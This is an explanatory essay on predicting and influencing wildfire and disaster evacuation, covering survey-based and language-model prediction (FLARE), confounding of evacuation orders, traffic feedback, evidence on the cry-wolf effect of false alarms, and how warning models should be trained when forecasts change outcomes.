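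Surveys can reveal motives and household circumstances that phones don't. Ji Yun Lee and Fangjiao Ma asked residents of California, Oregon and Colorado how they might behave in a wildfire, and received more than 700 responses. They used the answers to build machine learning models of evacuation and compared the results with the 2019 Tick fire. Officials ordered about 50,000 people in Los Angeles County to leave during that fire, according to Wong, Broader and Shaheen. Washington State University's *Researchers work to improve wildfire evacuation planning* reports that most people respond to orders, but that the response varies with education, earlier evacuations, home insurance and whether the household has a plan. Lee concluded that human behaviour "is really hard to predict and cannot be easily generalized".

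Polock, Dutta and Das (2026) later measured that difficulty in *Characterizing and Predicting Wildfire Evacuation Behavior*, using 853 responses to an online survey from the same three states. They sorted households into six groups, such as those with little access to a car and those with several animals to move. They then trained three models on three-quarters of the responses to predict when people would leave and how they would travel, and tested the models on the rest.

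The best model classified 62% of households correctly as early or late leavers. For the means of transport it reached 89%, which Polock and colleagues describe as highly reliable. But nearly everyone drives, so a model can score well on transport without learning much. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (accuracy − accuracy expected by chance) / (1 − accuracy expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means a model predicts no better than chance, and 1 means it predicts perfectly. The model's kappa was 0.24 for timing and 0.15 for transport, so by this measure it predicted timing better, although timing was supposedly the harder outcome. Chance alone would give about 87% accuracy on transport, and the model improved on that by about two percentage points.

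Polock and colleagues attribute the weak results on timing to missing information about the fire, such as smoke and how close the flames were. Their definition of "late" may also contribute. It includes households that wait for an official announcement, so a family that leaves the moment an order arrives counts as late. That family's departure time depends on when the agency issues the order, which no model could predict from a description of the household.

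### A language model that reasons about residents

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Perceptions to Decisions*, tried to predict evacuation with a large language model guided by behavioural theory. Their system, FLARE, draws on the Protective Action Decision Model, a widely used account of how people notice a threat, judge it and choose what to do. It works in four steps:

1. A regression finds the survey answers most closely related to how much people feared injury or death, and how much they feared damage to their home or neighbourhood.
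2. A classifier chooses which combination of these fears to use for each resident, based on which combination gave the best predictions for similar people.
3. The language model writes a short description of how the resident probably saw the danger and scores it from 1 to 5, using similar cases as a guide.
4. The language model reasons step by step to a yes or no. Its instructions include similar cases that it previously got wrong, with its own notes on why.

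Chen and colleagues call the last step reinforcement learning, but the language model itself does not change. Only the collection of past mistakes grows.

They tested FLARE on surveys from the Carr (2018) and Kincade (2019) fires in California and the Marshall fire (2021) in Colorado. The table gives the share of residents each method classified correctly, first on all three surveys combined and then when trained on one fire and tested on another. The hybrid choice model is a statistical method that also estimates how people perceived the danger.

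| Method | All surveys combined | Trained on Marshall, tested on Kincade | Trained on Kincade, tested on Marshall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE with Claude 3.5 | 89.5% | 76.5% | 87.0% |
| FLARE with GPT-4o | 81.6% | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4o alone | 73.8% | 73.3% | 57.1% |
| Random forest | 73.5% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Hybrid choice model | 73.2% | 67.8% | 59.3% |
| Logistic regression | 69.7% | 65.0% | 62.0% |

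About three-quarters of people in the combined surveys left, so predicting that everyone leaves would be right about three-quarters of the time. None of the older methods clearly beat that, but FLARE with Claude 3.5 did. Much of the gain comes from FLARE's reasoning template and memory of mistakes. Without them, the GPT-4o version's accuracy fell from 81.6% to 70.8%.

In the Kincade test, the random forest scored highest by predicting that everybody would leave, which is useless to an agency that wants to find the people who will stay. FLARE with Claude 3.5 found 87% of those who stayed, but 57% of the people it predicted would stay had left. An agency sending officers door to door might accept that many wasted visits.

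These tests differ from forecasting a response. Respondents described their decisions five months to more than a year after the fire, and their memory of how threatened they felt may depend on what happened to them. An agency would not have those answers while a fire was approaching. The share of respondents who left ranged from 54% in the Marshall fire to 89% in the Carr fire. That share may matter more for planning traffic than which households leave, and three fires are too few to learn what determines it.

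### Why a good fit does not show what an order does

Even an accurate model may be wrong about what would happen if officials changed their decision. Officials issue evacuation orders for the places in most danger, where many people would leave anyway. The model's coefficient for an order therefore reflects both how persuasive the order is and how dangerous the situation was, a problem statisticians call confounding.

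Suppose the county around the canyon town has 2,000 households, half of them near a fire. An evacuation order makes a household ten percentage points more likely to leave, whether or not it is near the fire. Officials mostly order households near the fire to leave.

| All numbers invented | Ordered to leave | Of these, left | Not ordered | Of these, left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the fire | 900 | 720 (80%) | 100 | 70 (70%) |
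| Far from the fire | 100 | 20 (20%) | 900 | 90 (10%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 740 (74%) | 1,000 | 160 (16%) |

Households with an order were 58 percentage points more likely to leave than those without one, nearly six times the true effect. A model given only the orders would predict that everyone with an order leaves and everyone else stays. Its predictions would be correct for 79% of households, which compares well with the published models.

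Now suppose the county orders everyone out in the next fire, to be safe. Based on the old records, planners would expect 74% of the 2,000 households, or 1,480, to leave. Only 1,000 would leave, because the order adds just ten percentage points to the departure rate in the distant half of the county. The relationship between orders and departures has changed because the county changed who receives an order, even though the residents are the same.

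In this example, adding distance to the model would solve the problem, since distance is the only other thing that matters. Real residents also react to smoke, falling embers, the wind and what their neighbours do, and few surveys record what these were when residents made their decision. Adding more household characteristics does not make up for this missing information. To separate the effect of an order from the effect of the danger that prompted it, researchers need orders to vary for some reason unrelated to the danger.

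Confounding can also make orders look weaker than they are. In Los Angeles, compliance was lower when orders came late, and the delay itself may have been the cause. But orders may also come late where a fire moves too fast for people to get out, or where officials misjudged the danger, and either could reduce departures even if the order was persuasive. Orders also influence people who do not receive them. If an unwarned household leaves because it hears about an order next door, the gap between warned and unwarned households shrinks, and the order seems less effective than it was. In the high-income parts of Valparaíso, the small gap could mean that alerts had hardly any effect or that they influenced warned and unwarned households alike.

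A controlled experiment avoids confounding because the researchers decide who sees which message. FREE Network's *Saving Lives During War* (2025) describes one with 2,006 Ukrainians. Respondents rated messages with a clear evacuation plan as much more effective, while the way a message framed the danger made little difference. But these were survey ratings, and a message that people rate highly may not make them leave. The Ukrainian phone study measured real movement but could not vary what the alerts said.

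### When departures change the road

Once people get into their cars, each household's departure affects everyone behind it. According to *Using Artificial Intelligence for Safe and Effective Wildfire Evacuations* (Zhao, Lovreglio and Kuligowski), planners usually estimate who leaves, when, how and where to with a choice model, then use these estimates in a traffic model to simulate the roads. *A Theoretical Framework Explaining Evacuation Travel Behaviour In Bushfires* (2026) notes that researchers understand destinations, transport and routes less well than the decision to leave.

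In this arrangement, people's choices affect traffic, but traffic doesn't affect their choices. In a real evacuation, someone who sees a queue at the end of the street may decide to stay, and someone who hears that the road is filling up may leave early. Wong and colleagues examined 11 Californian wildfires and found that heavy use of private cars led to congestion. Planners could include the effect of congestion on decisions by feeding the simulated delays back into the choice model and repeating the process until departures and delays are consistent with each other. This is another search for a fixed point, and like the published risk in the canyon town, it may settle or swing back and forth.

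In what planners call a shadow evacuation, people leave without being told to and add to the traffic. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the canyon town has 1,200 cars and its only road out can carry 600 an hour, so the road would clear in two hours. If officials order the town to leave two and a half hours before the fire arrives, everyone should get out. But if 600 cars from an unwarned village join the same road, clearing it takes three hours, and 300 cars are still waiting when the fire arrives. This could happen even if the departure model were exactly right about the town.

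Elejalde and colleagues recommend evacuating in phases, starting with the most endangered areas. This spreads out traffic only if the people who are supposed to wait do so. Their evidence suggests that many might not, although phone counts can't show how many of the missing devices were on the road.

Route guidance can also change the traffic it predicts. Suppose 1,000 drivers can choose between two roads, and each road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 20 cars on it (these numbers are invented). At first everyone uses the main road, which takes 60 minutes. A navigation app predicts 10 minutes on the empty back road and recommends it to everyone. If they all follow the advice, the back road takes 60 minutes and the main road takes 10, so the app then recommends the main road to everyone.

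| Drivers on the main road (invented numbers) | Drivers on the back road | Main road | Back road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 60 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 0 | 1,000 | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 500 | 500 | 35 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 600 | 400 | 40 minutes | 30 minutes |

The app can avoid the swings by sending half the drivers each way, which makes a forecast of 35 minutes come true on both roads, but it must then give different advice to people in the same place. Habit can also split drivers between the roads. Lee and Ma found that many people evacuate by familiar routes and don't necessarily use GPS navigation. If 600 of the 1,000 drivers stay on the main road out of habit, the app can send the other 400 to the back road, as the last row shows. Its advice will still be correct because the back road will be faster, although the drive will take 30 minutes instead of the predicted 10.

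People who take their usual road out of habit may find it blocked by a fallen tree or a landslide, as Lee warned. An app that chooses routes only by speed may send drivers toward a fire, since a road may be empty because the flames are close to it. Designers would have to give the app current fire forecasts and road closures as well as traffic data.

Successful traffic guidance distorts the records, as a successful evacuation does. If an app diverts enough drivers to prevent a jam on the main road, a traffic model retrained without a record of the advice would underestimate the risk of sending more drivers down that road.

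## Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

If people evacuate after an alert and the danger never arrives, they may be slower to leave next time, so one forecast can change the response to the next. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied this old worry in *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms* (1984). According to the magazine Nautilus, he threatened people with painful shocks, then cancelled the shocks, and found that each false alarm made the warnings less credible.

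For the cry-wolf effect to occur, people have to notice that an alarm was false, trust its source less as a result, and become less likely to act on the next warning. Few studies test all three steps together.

False alarms seem to have made residents less willing to act on warnings in Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people below a dam in Washington State. Between July 2020 and early 2024, the siren that warns of a dam failure went off eight times by mistake. The first time, residents believed it and jammed the roads out of town. One of them, Collienne Becker, told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found nobody else coming. But the director of the town's senior centre said the false alarms had left the centre better prepared.

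### Whether people notice

Everyone in Carnation could tell when an alarm was false, because a dam failure would have flooded the town. False tornado warnings are harder to recognize, and Trainor and colleagues point out that the US National Weather Service has no routine way to tell the public afterwards that a warning was a false alarm, or why. They interviewed 804 people by phone after 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, and asked them to rate how common false alarms were in their area, from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time). About 65% answered 1 or 2, although in most of the areas more than half of tornado warnings were false alarms.

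After adjusting for other differences between respondents, Trainor and colleagues found that a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict how common people thought false alarms were. People who trusted their local forecasters thought false alarms were rarer.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Residents thought tornado warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates of the false alarm ratio did not correlate with the actual ratio in their county. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, a study of 997 residents of Kyushu, Japan, also found no significant relationship between perceived and actual false alarm ratios, whichever definition of a correct warning people used.

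Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, did find a connection. They matched a large regional survey with the weather service's archives and concluded that people's views of the service's accuracy depend partly on what they have experienced. The four studies are compatible if people barely notice false alarms.

### Trust and stated intentions

Ripberger and colleagues also found that people who considered the warnings inaccurate trusted the weather service less, and that those who trusted it less were less likely to say they would protect themselves in a hypothetical tornado warning. This fits the later links in Breznitz's chain. But the same people answered all the questions in one survey, so the distrust may have come first and made them judge the warnings more harshly. People also may not do what they say they would.

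Other surveys disagree on the direction of the relationship. In Kyushu, people who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate, though the effect was weaker among those who felt pleased or relieved when a flood did not come. For tornadoes, Lim and colleagues found that people who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take protective action. This may be because people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also take warnings more seriously. If so, a person's estimate of the false alarm ratio partly reflects how closely they follow the weather, and these surveys cannot isolate the effect of the false alarms themselves.

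### Experiments that set the number of false alarms

Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding who receives false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, asked volunteers to keep a town's roads free of ice. On each of 60 simulated nights, a volunteer saw a temperature forecast and a computer's advice, then chose whether to spend $1,000 of virtual money on salt. A volunteer who didn't salt lost $5,000 if the roads froze, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

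*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes the design. Every group had the same weather, with 18 freezing nights, but the chance of freezing at which the computer recommended salt differed between groups.

| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salt | Nights with that advice | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Freezing nights without that advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
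| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 |

The 354 students in LeClerc's analysis trusted the forecasts more when there were fewer false alarms, but they followed the advice most closely in the two groups with intermediate false alarm rates. The computer with the fewest false alarms also did not recommend salting on 11 of the 18 freezing nights, which probably explains why students in that group relied on it less. LeClerc and Joslyn concluded that slightly lowering the false alarm rate made no significant difference to whether people followed the advice. But showing the chance of freezing alongside the advice improved both compliance and the quality of decisions.

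Lost trust may also be hard to regain. In an earlier version of the task, LeClerc gave some volunteers a run of less accurate forecasts and then more accurate ones, and their trust did not recover.

*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2024) describes an online experiment with 2,000 UK residents that separated false alarms from missed events. In each of ten simulated seasons, participants had 500 points and would lose them all if the weather was extreme, unless they bought protection. They saw a forecast and then said how much they would pay for protection. The forecast came with a warning if the stated chance of extreme weather was 60% or more.

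For nine seasons, one group received accurate probabilities, another received too many warnings, and another too few. In the tenth season everyone received an accurate forecast, so any difference between the groups came from their earlier experience.

| Forecasts in the first nine seasons | Seasons with a false alarm | Seasons with a missed event | False alarm ratio | Average offer in season 10 after a warning | Average offer in season 10 without a warning |
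|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 13% | 13% | about 25% | 330 points | 170 points |
| Too many warnings | 48% | 14% | about 58% | 305 points | 170 points |
| Too few warnings | 13% | 47% | about 80% | 349 points | 202 points |

People who had received too many warnings offered 25 points (about 8%) less after a warning than people who had received accurate forecasts. This cry-wolf effect was small, and the stated probability had a larger influence on their offers.

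The results for the group with too few warnings are harder to explain by the usual account. About 80% of its warnings were false alarms, the highest ratio of the three groups, but its members offered the most after a warning. They had received an average of only one or two warnings each and had often seen extreme weather arrive without one. They seem to have learned that the forecasts understated the danger, and to have given that more weight than the share of false alarms. If people judge real warnings the same way, the false alarm ratio that agencies publish is a poor predictor of whether people will respond.

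In both experiments, people learned the outcome after every forecast and had only a little money at stake. The results show that false alarms can weaken people's response to later warnings, but not how much they would affect a family deciding whether to leave home.

### Deaths and sheltering in real tornadoes

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) looked for this effect in US casualty records from 1986 to 2004. They compared tornadoes in areas with different false alarm ratios, adjusting for other factors that affect casualties. An increase of one standard deviation in the local ratio, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. They also estimated that a fall in the national ratio over the period had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

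These effects on casualties are large, but casualty records don't show who took shelter, so Simmons and Sutter had to infer that people in areas with many false alarms responded less. Another possible explanation is that storms in some areas are harder to forecast. Forecasters there might issue more false alarms and also give less useful warnings of real tornadoes, so more people would die even if people there took warnings as seriously as people elsewhere.

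Trainor and colleagues came closer to measuring how people respond, because they asked what people had done in an event within the past few weeks. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have acted. They estimate that a ten-percentage-point increase in the ratio reduces the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%. If 60% of people in a county would otherwise act, that would lower the share to 55%. The effect on taking shelter, as opposed to doing nothing, was about twice as large.

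The interviews do not show how this could happen. A county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict how common people there thought false alarms were, and their estimates did not predict how they responded to warnings. People may learn from false alarms without being able to report it, or the counties may differ in some other way that affects sheltering. The study covered only 17 events, in places as different as the Bronx and rural Oklahoma, so the county ratio had at most 17 different values. Only 11% of the households in the sample took part, and 31% of respondents were over 65, compared with 13% of residents. Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution about the result.

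Lim and colleagues had five times as many respondents and found that neither the actual false alarm ratio nor the number of tornado warnings in a county predicted whether people took protective action.

In 1996, officials ordered evacuations of the South Carolina coast for Hurricane Bertha and again for Hurricane Fran, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. Dow (1998), working with Susan Cutter, studied how residents responded to the repeated orders. Trainor and colleagues cite the study as evidence against a cry-wolf effect. According to LeClerc's summary, false alarms bothered residents less than the feeling that official warnings took no account of their own circumstances. LeClerc also cites an analysis of earlier hurricanes which suggests that most people who evacuate unnecessarily will evacuate again.

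### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement could come from people barely noticing false alarms. As an invented example, suppose that the false alarm ratio in a county rises by 20 percentage points but residents' estimate of it rises by only two. If each point on their estimate lowers the share who take shelter by half a point, sheltering falls by one point. A survey of 4,000 people, half of them in such a county, would probably miss this, because chance alone often produces differences of one or two points. In an experiment that shows people every false alarm, their estimate might rise by the full 20 points, and sheltering would fall by ten.

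This would explain why an effect appears in experiments but not in the survey by Lim and colleagues. It doesn't explain the large effects that Simmons and Sutter and, separately, Trainor and colleagues found in real tornadoes, where people had little idea how many warnings were false. Other differences between places may account for part of those effects.

The evidence for a cry-wolf effect is weaker for hurricanes than for tornadoes, although leaving home for a hurricane is far more disruptive than sheltering from a tornado for a few minutes. Disruption does not explain this pattern either, since it should make people less forgiving of unnecessary evacuations. A more likely reason is that people can follow a hurricane for days and see it strike the next state, which makes the warning look reasonable even though their own town escaped.

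The best-supported conclusion is that false alarms reduce people's response to later warnings when people experience them repeatedly and can see no good reason for them, as in Carnation. The evidence that an agency's overall false alarm ratio has a large effect is much weaker. When people respond less over time, false alarms are not necessarily the cause. In Ukraine, the response faded about as fast where false alarms were rare as where they were common.

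### Close calls and explained cancellations

The four-cell table that agencies use counts a warning as a false alarm whether the danger narrowly missed a town or never existed. In *False Alarms and Close Calls* (2007), Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues argued that this gives forecasters no credit for close calls, and proposed a scale running from a hit to a complete false alarm.

Many people make a similar distinction. When Trainor and colleagues asked what a false alarm was, 41% of respondents described a warning that was reasonable at the time, such as one for a funnel cloud that never touched the ground. Another 35% described a warning without good cause, and a few of them suspected forecasters of lying. About 7% described a siren test or malfunction.

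The invented canyon town shows how much the definition matters. As before, officials warn the town on 100 days, everyone leaves each time, and somebody dies on two of those days.

| What happened on the 100 warned days (all numbers invented) | Days |
|---|---|
| No fire started nearby | 60 |
| A fire burned nearby but did not reach the town | 30 |
| A fire reached the town and killed nobody | 8 |
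| A fire reached the town and killed somebody | 2 |

The false alarm ratio is 98% if only deaths count, 90% if any fire that reaches the town counts, and 60% if any nearby fire counts. Residents who come home to burnt houses are unlikely to think the warning was false, even if nobody died. On the 30 days when a fire stopped short of the town, whether residents think the warning was false may depend on whether anyone tells them how close the fire came.

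An agency can therefore influence how people see a false alarm afterwards. In *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note for the Warning Research Centre at University College London, Mackie advises agencies to explain why each false alarm occurred, and says that people who understand the reason usually respond just as readily to the next warning. (The note uses "near miss" differently, to mean a dangerous event that came without a warning but did no harm.) LeClerc cites research in which drivers tolerated false alarms in their cars better when they could recognise the cause. These findings make the advice plausible, but a stronger test would be to explain a false alarm to only some residents, then compare how the two groups respond to the next real warning.

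In 2026, Wellington, New Zealand, declared a state of emergency because forecasters expected a powerful swell to flood coastal homes, and hundreds of people left. A buoy recorded a wave about 10 metres high, but damage on shore was limited, and commentators asked whether officials had overreacted. In *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems*, Eaves, Dyer and Renwick point out that scientists could be confident about the size of the waves but not about flooding on a particular street, which also depends on the tide and the shape of the coast. They recommend that officials publish a review after each emergency and discuss it with residents.

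Eaves and colleagues also argue that apparent warning fatigue can be distrust of the institutions that issue the warnings. When councils in the Hawke's Bay region declared emergencies before a cyclone in April 2026, one mayor refused to declare one and suggested that the country was becoming "woke" about such declarations. A resident who agreed with the mayor might ignore the next warning even if earlier ones had been accurate.

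### The mistaken alert in Los Angeles

During the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, officials sent an evacuation alert intended for a small area, but it reached phones across the whole county, which has more than 9 million residents. Husker, Vaiciulyte and colleagues (2025) report in *From fire to fault* that some of the equipment that transmits alerts also stored them during power cuts and sent them long afterwards.

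Rozdilsky and Baldasaro considered the mistaken alert especially troubling because real evacuation alerts were going out nearby at the same time. Officials then sent a correction. Rozdilsky and Baldasaro compare this with a false alert about a nuclear incident sent to millions of people in Ontario in 2020, which took 108 minutes to correct. In Hawaii in 2018, residents waited 38 minutes to learn that no missile was coming. In a later survey, some residents said they would be readier for the next alert, but at least one said he could never trust the agency again.

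Husker and colleagues surveyed people about the alerts they had received during the Los Angeles fires. The mistaken alert had little effect on trust in the phone alert system, and people who had received more alerts trusted the system more. The most dissatisfied were those who had to evacuate but received their alert late or not at all. Similarly, missed events had a lasting effect in the online experiment by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues. Respondents trusted Watch Duty most, an app with a regularly updated map of the fires, which would also have let them check an alert for themselves.

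Vaiciulyte reports in *Early Warnings for Natural Hazards* that only a small minority of people in the same survey consistently ignored alerts, but that people's stress rose significantly after the first alert, which was itself something they had to cope with.

These results are encouraging, but they come from a conference poster whose abstract gives no sample size. People near the flames probably received the most alerts and had the most reason to be grateful for them, so the link between alerts and trust does not show that sending more alerts creates trust. Respondents also described their trust only after the fires. To learn whether the mistake weakened later responses, researchers would have to see what the same people do at the next evacuation order. Vaiciulyte writes that very little is known about how people experience repeated alerts during a crisis.

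### A model of why residents might doubt an order

In Breznitz's account, people lose trust because they remember earlier false alarms. Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi (2019), in *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation*, show that residents could also doubt an order because they understand why officials gave it. Their model is a game between an authority, such as a fire department, and one person who may have to evacuate.

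1. There is either a real threat or none. Both players know how likely a threat is in general.
2. A detector tells the authority whether there is a threat, and is right with a known probability of at least one half.
3. The authority decides whether to order an evacuation.
4. If it does, the other player uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely it is that the threat is real, then leaves or stays.

The evacuee cannot see the detector, and cannot leave without an order. Let α be the probability of a real threat given an order, d the loss from being caught in one, w the cost of leaving, and p the chance of suffering the loss despite having left. The evacuee leaves if

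α(1 − p)d ≥ w

Officials similarly weigh the burdens on themselves, including the burden of giving the order, and consider how likely the evacuee is to obey. The cry-wolf effect appears when leaving is a greater burden on the evacuee than on the authority. Officials then want people to leave even on some days when the detector finds no threat, and residents know this.

Suppose the canyon town's detector is right 80% of the time, and there is a real threat on 20 of every 100 days (all numbers here are invented).

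| Detector's report | Days | Days with a real threat |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 32 | 16 (50%) |
| No threat | 68 | 4 (6%) |

Residents will leave only if the chance of a real threat is at least about 35%, but officials would like everyone out even at 6%. If officials gave orders only when the detector reported a threat, half of the orders would be justified and everyone would obey. Officials would then be tempted to give orders on the other days too, to protect people on the four that are dangerous. If they gave orders every day, only 20% would be justified and nobody would leave.

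In the model, the players settle between these extremes. Officials give an order on all 32 days when the detector reports a threat and on a quarter of the other days. This adds 17 orders, one of which is for a real threat. About 35% of all orders (17 of 49) are then justified, so residents gain as much by staying as by leaving, and only some of them leave. The extra orders, meant to protect people on a few more days, raise the false alarm ratio from 50% to 65% and end full compliance.

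The numerical example that Rigos and colleagues give does not produce the effect they describe. They set the chance of a threat at 0.05%, the loss at $1.5 million, the cost of leaving at $200 and p at 1%, and report partial compliance when the detector is right 80% of the time. But even if an order gave no information, leaving would save an expected 0.0005 × 0.99 × $1.5 million, or about $742. That is well above $200, so under the model's own rule the evacuee would always obey. The general argument holds only where an order has to persuade people who would otherwise stay.

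Rigos and colleagues prefer to restore trust by improving detection. If the canyon town's detector were right 95% of the time, it would report no threat on 77 of 100 days, and only one of those days would be dangerous. Officials who thought that risk too small to justify an evacuation would order one only on the other 23 days. Nineteen of those orders would be justified, so everyone would leave. Making orders more burdensome for officials to give would also restore trust, but Rigos and colleagues consider this wasteful.

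They also recommend announcing drills in advance. Residents who cannot tell a drill from a real order know that any order might be a drill. Suppose officials in the canyon town gave orders only when the original detector reported a threat, but also held 15 unannounced drills. Only 16 of the 47 orders (34%) would then be justified, and residents would stop leaving. Announced drills avoid this because nobody mistakes them for warnings.

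In this model, the evacuee knows from the start how accurate the detector is and how the authority behaves, so a false alarm caused by bad luck does not change how they respond to later warnings. Real residents have to work out both from a handful of warnings, and may mistake a run of bad luck for a careless agency. A better detector would therefore restore compliance only if residents learned that it was better, and the surveys suggest that most people have little idea how accurate their warnings are. Unlike the evacuee in the model, real residents can also see smoke and leave on their own.

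## How should a warning model be trained?

Most records of past emergencies describe people whom officials had already warned, and whose response may have depended on earlier warnings. A developer who trains a model on such records must first decide whether it should predict the hazard alone, the recorded outcome, or the outcome under each action officials might take.

### Three targets, three different answers

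Suppose the county can evacuate only one place on a high-danger day. Besides the canyon town and the village, the county now includes a hamlet whose only road runs through dry forest, so leaving is almost as dangerous as staying. Last season officials evacuated only the canyon town.

| Place (all numbers invented) | Chance that fire arrives | Risk of a death without an order | Risk of a death with an order | Risk in last season's records |
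|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canyon town | 10% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Village | 30% | 4% | 1% | 4% |
| Hamlet | 15% | 12% | 11% | 12% |

A hazard model would send the buses to the village, where fire is most likely to arrive. A model trained on recorded deaths would send them to the hamlet, where an order barely helps. Predicting the risk without an order would correct the canyon's figure, but the buses would still go to the hamlet. Only a model that predicts the outcome both with and without an order would send them to the canyon, where an order lowers the risk by eight percentage points.

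Predicting the hazard is still useful. An evacuation does not change where the fire goes, so the records stay valid however well the warnings work. Fires are also far more common than deaths, so the model has more examples to learn from. But a hazard model does not account for who is in the way or what they can do about it, and fire crews can change the hazard too.

A model trained on recorded outcomes predicts what will happen if officials keep acting as they did before. That may be enough for a hospital to plan its staffing, but not for officials to decide whether to act differently. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe US school districts that predict each student's chance of graduating and then help those with a low chance. If the help works, a model retrained on the results could stop flagging the students who need it.

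To predict the outcome under each action, a model has to learn from similar cases in which officials took different actions, so its training data must record what they did.

### What the record must contain

For every zone and every dangerous day, an agency should store whether it sent a warning, what the warning said, when it went out, which area it covered, and the forecast behind it. Days without a warning matter just as much, because they are the comparison for days with one.

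Imprecise timing can undermine a study, as when the Valparaíso researchers counted phone towers as warned before any alert had covered them. Mismatched geographic areas cause a similar problem. The US National Weather Service issues heat alerts for forecast zones, some smaller than a county, while health records often cover whole counties. Researchers who combined the two gave each county the alert history of its most populous zone, so they counted some residents as warned who were not.

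Agencies are perhaps most likely to discard the forecast. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) calculate the error this adds when each unit of change in the forecast changes the outcome by a constant amount α. If developers train a model while one set of forecasts is in use and apply it under another, its squared error grows by α² times the average squared gap between the two sets. In the gradual version of the canyon town, α is −0.8. When the published risk fell from 10% to 2%, deaths occurred on 8.4% of days instead of 2%, so a model trained on the first season's records was wrong by 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 percentage points. Collecting more records under the old forecast would not have reduced that error.

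### Why a fixed rule leaves nothing to compare

The quantity that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues want to learn is

E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

This is the average outcome Y for cases with features x if somebody set the forecast to ŷ. The word "do" distinguishes setting the forecast from observing it. A second model, trained with both the features and the recorded forecast as inputs, estimates this quantity. This method is called predicting from predictions.

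The method fails if a fixed rule determines the forecast from the features. Suppose officials in the canyon order an evacuation on every windy day and never on a calm one, and the records show deaths on 2% of the windy days. The evacuations may have prevented deaths on other windy days, or they may have had no effect, and the records fit both explanations equally well.

| Explanation (all numbers invented) | Windy day with an order | Windy day without an order |
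|---|---|---|
| Orders make no difference | 2% | 2% |
| Orders prevent most deaths | 2% | 10% |

The explanations differ only in what they predict for windy days without an order, and the records contain no such days. More seasons under the same rule would not add any. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that every fixed rule has this problem, unless developers can make further assumptions about how the features and forecasts affect the outcome.

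Adding past forecasts to the training data can make a model worse. In one simulation, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues took US census data on income and added an artificial effect of the forecasts. With 200,000 records and forecasts made by a fixed linear rule, the model trained with the old forecasts relied entirely on them instead of the features. When the forecasts changed, it did worse than a model trained without them.

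### How chance and cut-offs help

Randomness in the forecasts solves the problem by producing cases that look alike but received different forecasts. This works only if the old model could have given any forecast that the new model might give in the same kind of case. In the simulation, a small amount of random noise in the forecasts was enough, though again with 200,000 records. Where forecasts affect people only through a decision, such as whether to order an evacuation, randomness in the decision is enough.

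A cut-off can also be used to estimate the effect of an evacuation order. Suppose the county orders an evacuation wherever the forecast risk is at least 5%. Zones at 4.9% and 5.1% face almost the same danger, but only those at 5.1% receive an order. If 40% of households leave just below the cut-off and 75% leave just above it (invented figures), the order raises the share who leave by about 35 percentage points. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

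The comparison by itself applies only to zones near the 5% threshold. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that it extends to all cases if the effects of the features and the forecast add together. Evacuation probably doesn't meet that condition, because an order has little effect where residents can already see flames. The comparison also fails if officials push a zone over the threshold because of something missing from the data, or if another measure, such as a road closure, starts at the same threshold. Analysts can find the zones near the threshold only if the agency stored the exact forecast and not just the order.

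Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also describe a way to learn a forecast's effect under a fixed rule without cut-offs, when the forecast is a more complicated function of the features than the outcome is. If deaths rose in a straight line with wind speed but the forecast also used the square of the wind speed, an agency could use the curve in the forecast to separate the forecast's effect on deaths from the wind's. But the agency would need to know the true shape of the relationship between wind and deaths, and no agency knows this.

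All these results assume that one person's forecast does not affect another's outcome. That assumption fails when neighbours copy each other and share a road, so an agency would have to compare whole zones or towns instead of households, and would have far fewer comparisons. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend changing a model in small steps, because conclusions become less reliable the further the new forecasts are from the old ones.

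### What officials may leave to chance

Randomness helps a model learn, but concern for people's welfare may rule it out, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues acknowledge. Lenders, for example, cannot assign interest rates at random under current regulation. The objection is much stronger when the decision is whether to tell people about a fire. A reasonable principle, familiar from clinical trials, is that officials may choose at random only between options when they have no good reason to prefer one over another.

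Message wording usually meets this test. Officials could write two messages that both contain all the essential information and assign them at random. Even if households decided independently, detecting a rise in departures from 50% to 55% would take roughly 1,600 households per message. A large evacuation could include that many, but phone alerts go to everyone in an area, so officials would have to assign messages by zone, which would increase the number needed.

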